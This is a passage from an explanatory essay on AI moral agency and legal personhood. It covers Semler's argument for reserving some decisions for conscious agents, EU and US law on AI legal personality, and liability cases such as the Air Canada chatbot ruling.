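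Semler would still reserve some decisions for human beings. She argues that when someone has to make a moral decision, we sometimes have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one. She calls the denial of this claim Indifference. Indifference looks plausible because we have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, so preferring a human to an equally competent machine may seem to be just prejudice in favour of our own species. Semler replies that some decisions call for more than moral agency, especially where relationships or some forms of responsibility are involved.

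The care robot might explain to the daughter exactly what it had done wrong, accept that her complaint was justified and never do it again. She might still want someone from the hospital to sit with her father, someone who could feel sorry, without doubting that the robot was a moral agent. This also makes it easier to accept Semler's earlier conclusion that moral agency doesn't require feeling, because we wouldn't have to give unfeeling agents every job that moral agents now do.

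### Legal persons

A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to answer a lawsuit. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent, so giving an AI system legal personhood wouldn't show that it could be to blame for anything. Lacking legal personhood wouldn't show that it isn't a moral agent either, because a robot could understand that it had done wrong even in a country where nobody could sue it.

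Lawmakers have recently been reluctant to recognise AI systems as legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. By 2020, however, the Parliament wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim against its manufacturer. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

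None of these rules depends on what an AI system can understand. A legislature could change its mind again for purely practical reasons, such as letting a robot hold insurance money for the people it injured. The danger is that the robot's owners would use its legal personhood to protect their own money, as people sometimes do with companies.

Companies have already tried to avoid liability by blaming their AI systems. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a man who had relied on incorrect information from Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused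 the harm autonomously. Under a rule like this, a court can make a manufacturer pay for the old man's hip without first deciding whether the robot understood him when he asked it to stop.
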